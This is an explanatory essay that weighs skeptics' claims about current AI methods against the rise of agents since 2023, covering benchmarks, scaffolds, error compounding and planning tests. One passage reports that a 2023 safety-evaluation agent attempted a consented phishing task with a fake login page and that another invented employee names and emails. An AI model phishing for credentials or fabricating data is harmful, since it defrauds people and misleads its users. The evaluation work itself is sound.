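# The growth of AI agents since 2023 as evidence against skepticism about current AI methods

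## What skeptics claimed in 2023 and what would count against them

Paradigm skepticism is the view that current AI methods will not produce dangerous general agents. These methods train large neural networks first on text and then through trial and reward, which is called reinforcement learning. In 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, many researchers held some version of this view. They thought that the new systems could not plan, reason about problems unlike those in their training data, or act on their own for long. Systems built with much the same methods have since taken on longer and longer jobs in programming, research and the use of ordinary software. Critics cite this growth as evidence that the skeptics were wrong. How strong that evidence is depends on what each skeptic claimed, because their claims differed.

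### The basic terms

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next in a text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and computing again. Researchers call such models auto-regressive. If a shop's website charges sales tax twice, a language model given the complaint and the faulty file can write a suggested correction, but it does nothing more.

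An agent is a language model run in a loop. To fix a program that doubles the tax on a bill, for example, it opens the files, runs the program, gets the wrong total back as output, edits a line and runs the program again, continuing until the total is right. The scaffold, which some sources call the harness, is the ordinary software around the model that carries out its commands, returns the results and stores notes and instructions.

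The tax bug is also a verifiable task, because a short test program can quickly check the total. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers have a model attempt many such problems and adjust the network towards the attempts that pass the check. This training produces reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps, such as possible causes of the double charge and ways to tell them apart, before they answer or change a file. Reasoning models reached the public only in late 2024, after the skeptics had made their original case.

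### The original claims

Hopes for agents were already high in 2023, when the survey *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* described agents that break a task into sub-tasks and revise their plans as circumstances change. Skeptics doubted that language models could do this at all.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a Turing Award winner, criticized the way language models generate text one token at a time. He argued that if every token has some small chance of leaving the set of correct answers, the chance that a whole answer is correct shrinks exponentially with its length. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), a listener's notes on a May 2023 lecture, records his forecast that auto-regressive models would have a very short shelf life. In a post that October, LeCun (2023) wrote that neither larger models nor more data would fix their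 weakness at reasoning and planning. He allowed that training could lower the error rate, but in a thread copied on a Japanese notebook page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he held that training could never remove the problem and that a solution would need models that are not auto-regressive.

His slides for a March 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), are more specific about what the models could and could not do. They list first drafts and help with writing code among the things the models were good for, and reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as calculators and search engines among the things they were not. LeCun advised researchers to abandon generative models, and reinforcement learning for most purposes, in favor of systems that learn a model of the world from video and other sensory input and plan with it. He expressed no doubt that machines will eventually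 surpass people in every domain. His objection was to one method, and PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that he again called auto-regressive models "doomed" in a September 2025 seminar.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, based his skepticism on experiments. His group tested GPT-3 on planning puzzles in 2022 and later tested GPT-4, whose modest score fell sharply when the group disguised the names of objects and actions. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) concluded that language models do "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they piece together something like the plans in their training text, and the result can pass for reasoning. In a footnote, he joked that if GPT-4 ever went rogue, one could stop it by giving it a simple planning problem.

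In a longer position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) added that a model cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own, because it spends the same time on each token however hard the question is. They also denied that models could check their own plans. In their experiments on a map-coloring type of problem, self-criticism made the results worse, because the model failed to recognize a correct solution when it had one and went on to a wrong one. They recommended having the model propose plans and separate, reliable software test them. They noted that plans that passed such tests would make better material for further training, which is fairly close to what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards later did.

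In June 2024 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a language model is a large "interpolative memory" that holds many small solution programs. In the interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he said that the model fetches a stored program and fills in the new values, whereas intelligence is the ability to put together a new program for a situation one has not seen before. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. According to Chollet, models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common on the internet, but failed at nine. A model that had the general rule would handle nine just as well. He had designed his own puzzle test, ARC, to make memorized solutions useless.

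Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and founder of two AI companies, published his case before ChatGPT existed. In a 2022 essay for Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that neural networks do well where rough results are enough but fail on cases far from their training data. He cited a Tesla that did not recognize a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road. He granted that larger networks predicted words better but denied that this amounted to comprehension. He proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, meaning explicit rules that operate on any input, as ordinary programs do. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

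Others shared these opinions. In December 2023, Willison (2023), a programmer with a widely read blog, quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard as saying that pretty much everybody agreed current language models were not a path to superintelligence. Howard, too, named planning as the missing piece.

### Cannot, will not soon, will not in general

"Language models can't do this" can mean that they will never be able to, that they won't be able to for some years, or that they will manage it only in familiar cases. People arguing about whether the skeptics were right often confuse these claims, which need different evidence to test.

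LeCun and Kambhampati both argue that something is impossible in principle, LeCun because errors accumulate and Kambhampati because models use constant time per token. Such claims aren't tied to a date, and one clear, repeatable counterexample would refute them, such as an agent that regularly produces a correct program after a very long sequence of actions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts LeCun's algebra but questions its application, because it assumes that errors are independent and that no later step can repair them, which are assumptions that need to be tested by experiment.

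Reasoning models test the two arguments differently. Kambhampati's argument is about the computation behind a single token, but a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers spends far more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. He and his colleagues partly anticipated this in a footnote, where they wrote that step-by-step prompts or training change the nature of the original prompt or training. He can therefore keep his argument, but only for models that answer immediately. LeCun can't limit his argument in this way, because reasoning models are still auto-regressive and his formula implies that a longer chain of steps should make the final answer worse.

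Claims that something will not happen soon need dates, and the skeptics gave few. Chollet, however, doubted that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year, and he predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years than in 2024. When asked how soon an employer would notice that a newly hired programmer was really a language model, he answered, "Probably on the first day." Fast progress counts directly against such forecasts, even if the systems remain far from perfect.

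Chollet and Marcus's central claim was that current methods would not yield *general* ability. Rising scores are much weaker evidence against this claim. Chollet told Patel that deep learning would keep paying off as it grew but would still not lead to general intelligence, because a system can reach any level of skill at any task that people can describe precisely in advance. He said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the spot to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. This test is fair but hard to run, since outsiders seldom know what the training data contained. Kambhampati compared the difficulty to the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may have shown something about a candidate's reasoning the first time it was asked but now mostly shows who has studied the question banks.

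Patel challenged this position by asking whether Chollet would still call it memorization if models did the work of every remote employee. Chollet replied that memorization could automate almost anything in a world that did not change. For someone worried about danger, this is a large concession, because a system with many skills but little ability to handle new situations might still do a great deal of harm. Chollet would answer that real environments, and presumably opponents too, do change.

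### The later position of Narayanan and Kapoor

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are often grouped with the other skeptics, but their predictions differ. In 2024 they were still fairly close to the older skeptics; their list of essays includes one from that June which says that scaling will run out and leaves only the date open. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, instead emphasizes how slowly AI's effects will come. It argues that AI may prove as transformative as electricity or the internet, which they also count as normal technologies, but that its effects will be slow because methods, the products built on them, and the adoption of those products move at separate speeds. In slides in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful.

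Their other argument concerns reliability. In February 2026, they and a co-author proposed that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, since reliability lags behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering, in which AI compresses only the middle layer. An agent may write the fix for the tax bug in minutes, but somebody still has to decide what the correct tax is and get the fix safely into the live shop.

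Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents to fix harder bugs each year, so such progress is not evidence against their view. Sudden mass layoffs after capability passed some threshold would count against it, as would reliability catching up with accuracy. Their critics mostly dispute their reasoning rather than cite such evidence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a technology whose effects arrive gradually at first need not resemble earlier technologies in other ways.

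### The argument against the skeptics and four replies

The case against paradigm skepticism has four premises:

1. The skeptics' view implied slow growth in the autonomy of AI systems, or none.
2. Autonomy grew fast.
3. The growth came from current methods.
4. The growth is general enough to matter for danger.

If all four hold, the skeptics' view of these methods led them to a false prediction, and there is much less reason to accept their assurances about danger. The argument does not prove that dangerous general agents will come, since growth can stop.

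The first premise fits some skeptics better than others. It fits Kambhampati, who denied that language models could produce executable plans on their own, and LeCun on planning and tool use. It fits LeCun less well on programming because, according to notes on his May 2023 talk, he said software engineering would be revolutionized. Chollet expected skill to keep growing, although his remark about the first day at work still commits him to a claim. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 position does not imply that capability would grow slowly.

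Skeptics rarely spend much effort on that premise, however. They have four replies, and each attacks one of the others.

One skeptical reply is that the tests are **contaminated**, meaning that test problems or their solutions have leaked into the training data, so higher scores reflect memory. This is an objection to premise 2, because the measured growth would overstate the real growth. Kambhampati made an early form of this reply with his disguised puzzles, as did Chollet when he described standard mathematics tests as memorization benchmarks. If the reply is right, gains should be much smaller on problems written after the model's training ended.

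The **brittleness** reply is that agents succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, or fail after a trivial change to the task. It also challenges the word "autonomy" in premise 2, since a person cannot leave an agent alone with a job if it fails unpredictably, however impressive its best run. A reporter for Fortune (2026) watched Claude Cowork, an office agent made by Anthropic, struggle to sort data in a spreadsheet and later build a sophisticated budget forecast without apparent trouble. This is the pattern the reply predicts, though one demonstration proves little. The reply has less force where failures do the user no harm, since he can run the agent again.

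The **scaffold-dependent** objection disputes premise 3 by attributing agents' gains mainly to the tools, checkers and instructions around the model. Kambhampati credited outside verifiers for correct plans from the start. You On AI's *Gary Marcus*, a reference page, quotes Marcus as saying that systems with added reasoning steps and tools have "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI". The dispute is partly about what counts as a current method. A model that calls a calculator is a hybrid by Marcus's definition, but AI companies also build such systems under the present approach, and which school gets the credit won't matter to anyone who fears them. The empirical part is easier to settle by holding the scaffold fixed, changing the model and measuring how much of the gain remains.

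One reply is that progress has been **narrow**, coming in a few favorable fields and not carrying over to the rest. This disputes premise 4. Newport writes in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* that almost every recent breakthrough has concerned computer code and mathematics, where the language is highly structured and specialized training data are plentiful. Both fields also have many tasks whose results can be checked automatically, and training that needs such checks should do most where they exist. The reply is compatible with premises 2 and 3. If it is right, agents will improve much more slowly at work whose results no program can score. It leaves open whether an agent that was good only at software and research could still be dangerous.

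## The failed agents of 2023 and the role of the scaffold

The first language-model agents to attract wide attention were short programs that repeatedly called GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They failed at most of what people asked of them, in ways that fit the skeptics' predictions. Later agents can do much harder tasks, so it matters whether the models improved or only the software around them.

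### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Toran Richards published AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, and Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI three days later. A BabyAGI user entered an objective and a first task. The program sent the task to the model and saved the reply in a database that it could later search by meaning. It then asked the model which new tasks followed from the result, asked it to rank the whole list by priority, and started over with the top task.

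AutoGPT gave the model more tools. In each round the model wrote its thoughts, a plan and one command, such as a web search or an instruction to save a file. The program ran the command, stored the result in memory and prompted the model for the next command. Neither project involved a new model, so any planning had to come from GPT-4.

Much of what went wrong follows from this design. BabyAGI had no step for checking that a task had succeeded, and since every result could lead to more tasks, the list could keep growing while the tasks drifted from the original objective. The first version also had no tools, so if the task was to find out what a venue charges, the result was whatever price the model wrote down, and later tasks treated that price as a fact. Users paid for each call to the model, so an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill until somebody stopped it.

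### What the tests of 2023 found

ARC Evals, a testing group that later became METR, built four agents of this general type, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports how each agent did on 12 tasks. Of the 48 runs, nine succeeded and three partly succeeded. All four agents found a password in a file system, but none set up a working Bitcoin wallet or installed a language model on a rented server.

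In the phishing task, the experimenters told an agent to obtain the login details of a student, who had consented to the test. The agent researched a different person with the same name, produced an unconvincing copy of the university's login page, and then got stuck clicking the wrong element on a web host's sign-up form. For one of the four agents, more than half of the uncompleted tasks ended in loops like this. Another agent made up names and email addresses when asked for a company's new employees. Agents that delegated work often forgot to pass on the account credentials. According to Kinniment and colleagues, the agents often made plausible plans and carried out many single steps correctly, but they could not overcome the difficulties that came up.

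Two benchmarks from the same year had similar results on more ordinary work. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, including LeCun, 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple but tedious for a person, such as how many patients a certain acne trial had enrolled according to a government website. People answered 92% correctly. GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools such as a web browser) answered 15% correctly, even though the experimenters picked suitable plugins for each question by hand. They also tested AutoGPT, which solved 14.4% of the easiest questions, against 9.1% for GPT-4 with no tools, but only 0.4% of the middle-level questions, against GPT-4's 2.6%. It took 11.7 minutes per question at that level, slightly longer than people needed. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's settings for GPT-4 were partly to blame.

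For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites, and wrote 812 tasks with programs to check the outcome. GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks, while computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample. GPT-4's success on one task was a poor predictor of its success on similar ones. It solved every task in only four of 61 groups in which the tasks differed only in details such as a name.

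Skeptics could fairly cite all this as support in 2023. But Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results did not establish an upper limit on what the same models could do. They said agents might soon improve through better scaffolds, further training and larger models.

### Why small errors ruin long tasks

One explanation of these failures is that errors compound over an agent's actions, as LeCun argued they do over a language model's tokens. If an agent has an independent chance e of making a fatal error at each step, its chance of getting through n steps is (1−e)<sup>n</sup>. With an error rate of 2%, an agent finishes a 50-step task about 36% of the time and a 200-step task less than 2% of the time.

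The same formula can also support optimism, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, pointed out. Solved for length, it says that an agent with step accuracy p succeeds at rate s on tasks of up to ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of 50%, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. When errors are rare, the length is roughly 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can handle. On a test with short questions, going from 99% to 99.9% would look like almost no progress. (The half-life model makes a similar calculation with working time in place of steps.)

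Both versions assume that every error is fatal. If an agent makes an error on 2% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.2% of steps have an unrepaired error, and its chance of finishing 200 steps rises from under 2% to about 67%. Repair is easiest when the error is visible and the agent can undo it, as when a program fails its test. Noticing the error doesn't help much once the agent has emailed the wrong customer. Even the ARC Evals agents recovered from some mistakes, especially when they got an informative error message.

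### An experiment on execution

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether real models behave as the formula assumes. To measure execution alone, they designed a task that required no planning or prior knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The experimenters could always generate new examples, which rules out memorized answers.

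In the first experiment the models gave each total without writing out intermediate steps. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time, yet the best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although a single step was no harder for the smaller ones.

The error rate was not constant either, because models made more mistakes as the task went on. To test whether the growing length of the text was the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did. They call this self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of errors with another error.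 The largest models handled a long record almost perfectly if it was correct, but they too got worse if it contained errors. The simple formula is therefore too optimistic for such models. Self-conditioning may also help explain why the agents of 2023 so rarely escaped from a loop, though nobody ran this experiment on them.

Reasoning models behaved differently. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3 was equally accurate at turn 100 whether its earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for success rather than for a likely continuation, or that it may help to start each turn without the earlier reasoning in the context. Deleting old turns also reduced the problem in ordinary models, so some of the benefit is available without new training. Telling a model to check its own answers did not fully fix the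 problem.

A last test measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not do four, while R1, its reasoning version, did more than 100. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps.

This is a problem for LeCun's argument, because the models that wrote long chains of steps did far better than those that answered immediately. His formula may still hold at some much greater length, but it gives no reason to expect that length to be short. However, the task is artificial, with only one correct path and few possible actions, and Sinha and colleagues call progress on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

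### Model or scaffold?

The DeepSeek comparison involves almost no scaffold, so the gain must have come from the model. The source of a gain is harder to identify for agents because developers usually change the model and the scaffold together, so the useful comparisons hold one of them fixed.

GPT-4's performance as an agent depended heavily on the scaffold. A table in *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists three agents running GPT-4 on GAIA's private questions. AutoGPT scored 5%, Chamomile 15% and FRIDAY 24%. On WebArena, the results collected in *WebOperator* (2025) put GPT-4 at 15.0% in one scaffold and 35.5% in another. The wording of instructions also mattered. Zhou and colleagues first told agents to stop if a task seemed impossible, and GPT-4 gave up on more than half of the feasible tasks. Deleting that instruction raised its score from 11.70% to 14.41%. Some of the agents' poor results in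 2023 were therefore due to bad scaffolds, but GPT-4 still failed most of the tasks with the better ones.

By 2025 the evidence was more mixed. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports GAIA results for many models in two scaffolds. GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% in one and 49.7% in the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 37.0% in the first and 64.2% in the second, but the second run also used a high reasoning setting, so the scaffold can't account for the whole gain. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 62.8% in the first scaffold, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4.1 and 37.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released that February. The answers to the 165 questions are public, so leaked data may have inflated the scores, but a better scaffold can't explain the differences between these three models because they all used the same one.

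Coding agents offer a more extreme case. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven of them. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines. It asks the model for a command, runs it in a terminal, adds the output to an ever-growing history and repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit on cost or steps. In outline, this is simpler than AutoGPT. Yet its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The developers reported these scores themselves, using different models at different dates, so the scores can't be used to rank the scaffolds. But they show that a capable model can fix many real bugs with very little scaffolding.

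Barbaste and colleagues also describe opposing evidence from Lin and colleagues, who started with a similarly bare scaffold and had software revise it automatically based on the agent's performance. The agent then scored 71.9% on the same benchmark, and the improved scaffold also worked with other families of models. Added tools and long-term memory accounted for the gain, while changes to the main instructions alone did not.

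Some users think benchmarks miss the importance of scaffolds altogether. According to the essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, much of the recent gain in real-world ability came from Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR overlooked that gain by testing models in its own plainer software. A reply on METR's behalf pointed out that METR had tested both products.

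METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes the test, which compared scaffolds by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop of action and result, and GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out. A METR researcher then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. To see how far chance could explain the differences, the researcher recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have done worse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

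METR lists several reasons for caution. Its connections to the two products were rough, and a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better in Codex. Quadrupling the limit on how much text Opus 4.5 could process in Claude Code barely changed the result. More important, people mostly use these products interactively, and the test had no user, though GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering one further help. A scaffold that makes it easier for a programmer to steer the agent could help a lot at work without improving the results of this test. The essay may therefore be right about everyday usefulness, but for autonomous work on METR's tasks, the gain from an elaborate scaffold was too small to detect. That result may not carry over to other settings, such as long video games or the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, where scaffolds are also in dispute.

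### Marcus's reading of Claude Code

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, around 500,000 lines in some 1,900 files according to Fortune (2026). Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, took the leak as proof that he had been right in his long-standing proposal to join neural networks with classical symbolic AI. He pointed to a file called print.ts, which has 3,167 lines and 486 branch points where the program chooses between alternatives by fixed rules. He regards this as classical symbolic AI and says Claude Code is "better because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

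A count of branch points is weak evidence for this. Most large programs have many, and *Claude Code Source Leak* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the same figure alongside a lack of automated tests and one enormous component. Marcus himself calls the symbolic part a mess. METR's comparison is a more direct test. If these rules were what made Claude Code good, Opus 4.5 should have done clearly worse in a simple loop, and it didn't.

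Marcus could answer that the simple loop is symbolic too, because it runs ordinary code and he counts any call to such code as a use of symbolic AI. In that broad sense he has a point, since a coding agent relies on compilers and tests to detect its mistakes. But the agents of 2023 also had fixed loops, and those at ARC Evals could run programs and read the error messages, yet they still got stuck. Since agents used symbolic code both when they failed and when they succeeded, it can't by itself explain the change.

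Researchers also disagree about whether more hand-written rules would help. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Nature that adding them "is probably a mistake". In the same article, LeCun, who agrees with Marcus about the limits of language models, calls neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Marcus describes combining neural networks with symbolic methods as only a starting point in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*.

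## Planning tests and reasoning models

Kambhampati's claim that language models can't plan is easier to test than most of the skeptics' claims, because a program can check whether a plan works. His group has tested new models on the same kind of puzzle since 2022, so its results also show when the models changed.

### A planning problem with three blocks

In a classical planning problem, the planner knows the starting situation, the goal and the exact result of every action. The standard example is Blocksworld, which has a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, and the blue block and a yellow one sit on the table. The goal is a tower with red at the bottom, blue in the middle and yellow on top.

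A state is the list of facts that are true at a given moment, such as "red is on blue" and "the hand is empty". An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The hand can pick up a block from the table only if the hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. Afterwards the hand is holding the block and is no longer empty, and the block is no longer on the table. The other actions are putting a block down on the table, stacking it on another block and unstacking it.

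The shortest plan has six steps: unstack red from blue, put red down, pick up blue, stack blue on red, pick up yellow, and stack yellow on blue. A planner that puts yellow on blue as soon as red is out of the way achieves half the goal, but it then has to undo that step because it can't pick up blue while yellow is on top.

A checker such as VAL, which most of the researchers below used, goes through the plan action by action from the first state. It tests each action's preconditions, updates the facts, and at the end tests whether the goal is true. It accepts any plan that works, even a roundabout one, and rejects any plan with an impossible step, even if the plan sounds sensible.

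### From GPT-4 to o1

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned problems of this kind into English prompts and translated the models' answers back into plans that software could check. A companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-4 solved about 34% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Training on examples did not help much either, as GPT-3 solved only about 20% of the test set after training on 1,000 solved problems.

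The group also wrote a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the logic and replaces the words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", stacking becomes "overcome", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The new words make no difference to an ordinary planning program, but GPT-4 solved only 4.3% of these problems when the prompt included a worked example and one problem out of 600 when it didn't. Explaining every disguised term in terms of blocks in the prompt raised its score only to 10%. If GPT-4 had been working from the stated rules, the names should have mattered little, so this was good evidence for Kambhampati's view that the models retrieved plans rather than reasoning them out.

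OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Within about a week, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported how it did on the same problems. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary ones and 52.8% of the disguised ones, where no earlier model had reached 5%. In case o1 had seen the disguise in training, the researchers made a new one out of random strings, and o1 still solved 37.3% of the problems.

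Its success did not extend to longer plans. On 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, all of which needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%, and most of those needed fewer than 28. (The group suspected that OpenAI had capped the preview's reasoning, which may have lowered its scores.)

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner", unlike the "approximate retrievers" before it, and speculated that it was a fundamentally different kind of system. Calling o1 a new kind of system gives little support to skepticism about current methods, because those methods also produce reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1, for example, has the same underlying network as V3 but was trained differently.

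### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati's group recommends LLM-Modulo, which combines a model with a checker that tests each plan against a formal description of the problem. If the plan fails, the checker's error message goes into the next prompt and the model tries again. In the group's earlier tests, this loop solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of a set of delivery problems. The group also gave a model's faulty plan to a conventional planner that repairs plans. The planner needed fewer search steps than when it started from a random plan or no plan, so the faulty plans contained useful information.

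The loop also works with reasoning models. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that adding a checker to o1 improved its performance and guaranteed that every plan the combined system returned was correct. However, the system may return no plan, and a "correct" plan will fail if the formal description of the problem is wrong. Such a description is easy to write for stacking blocks but much harder for something like moving an office.

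### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published the best-known skeptical study of reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
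- Checker Jumping has red and blue checkers in a row, which must trade places by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own is present.
- Blocks World is the block-stacking problem again.

A simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used less text. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero as the puzzles grew further. The amount of reasoning text grew with puzzle size until shortly before accuracy collapsed and then shrank, although the models were mostly well below their output limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping did not help either. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into fundamental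 barriers to general reasoning.

### Which objections hold

The main reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that Lawsen says Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote. It makes three objections, some stronger than others.

One objection is that the models ran out of tokens. Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2<sup>n</sup>−1 moves, and Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens to write. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model can write out the solution for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191 moves). The objection is right about the largest puzzles, and Apple later removed those with more than 12 disks. But accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and the solution for eight disks takes only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens.

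Lawsen acknowledged this gap and suggested that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, quoting one that did so "to avoid making this too long". That can't explain most of the failures, because they involved wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first illegal or mistaken move typically came around move 40. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Lawsen's explanation by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. It still failed at around eight disks.

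The objection to River Crossing is correct. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. The revised study covers five pairs or fewer. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the models mostly failed at three pairs anyway, where the solution takes just 11 moves. However, this seems to have been a weakness of particular models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-person boats, the type used in Apple's three-pair puzzle, and it reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version is easier than it looks, because two pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and so on until everyone is over. The same model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which allow far fewer valid routes, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, at least in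 this puzzle.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues had deliberately excluded tools. They argue that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could produce one without understanding the problem. That is a fair objection if the question is how models reason, but writing a program is an ordinary way for an agent with a computer to do the job, and a sensible way for a person. A better test of the objection would use a puzzle for which nobody had published a program.

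Apple's study still shows that reasoning models of early 2025, working without tools, made mistakes well within their output limits while carrying out procedures that similar models could write as programs. This is the kind of weakness in execution that Sinha and colleagues measured with running totals. The study did not show that the weakness was fundamental, and it tested too few models to measure how fast the weakness was going away.

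### A million correct moves

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used small language models that were not reasoning models to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model covered a single move, so the text of earlier moves could not interfere. The software discarded answers with warning signs such as a wrong format, since the move in such an answer may be wrong too. It kept sampling answers for each move until one was k votes ahead of every other.

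Suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability p, and that all its mistakes are the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. If the mistakes are independent, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)<sup>k</sup>).

With p at 99%, a model without voting has practically no chance of finishing a million moves. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to about 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. A little extra checking at each step is therefore enough to overcome the compounding of errors that LeCun described.

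However, the experiment did not test whether a system can find a plan, because Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into steps in advance. They left open how a system could discover such a division by itself. The result also depends on the scaffold more than almost any other in this debate. A skeptic can accept it and still hold that the intelligence was in the division of the task.

### Language models against classical planners

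*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests whether newer models can find long plans alone. A later revision includes a 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers generated 360 new problems in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld, package delivery and elevator control. The problems are much larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt and no tools. The researchers compared the models with LAMA, a common baseline planner, and two winners from the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem. In a disguised version of the problems, random strings replaced all names.

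| System | Standard problems solved (of 360) | Disguised problems solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

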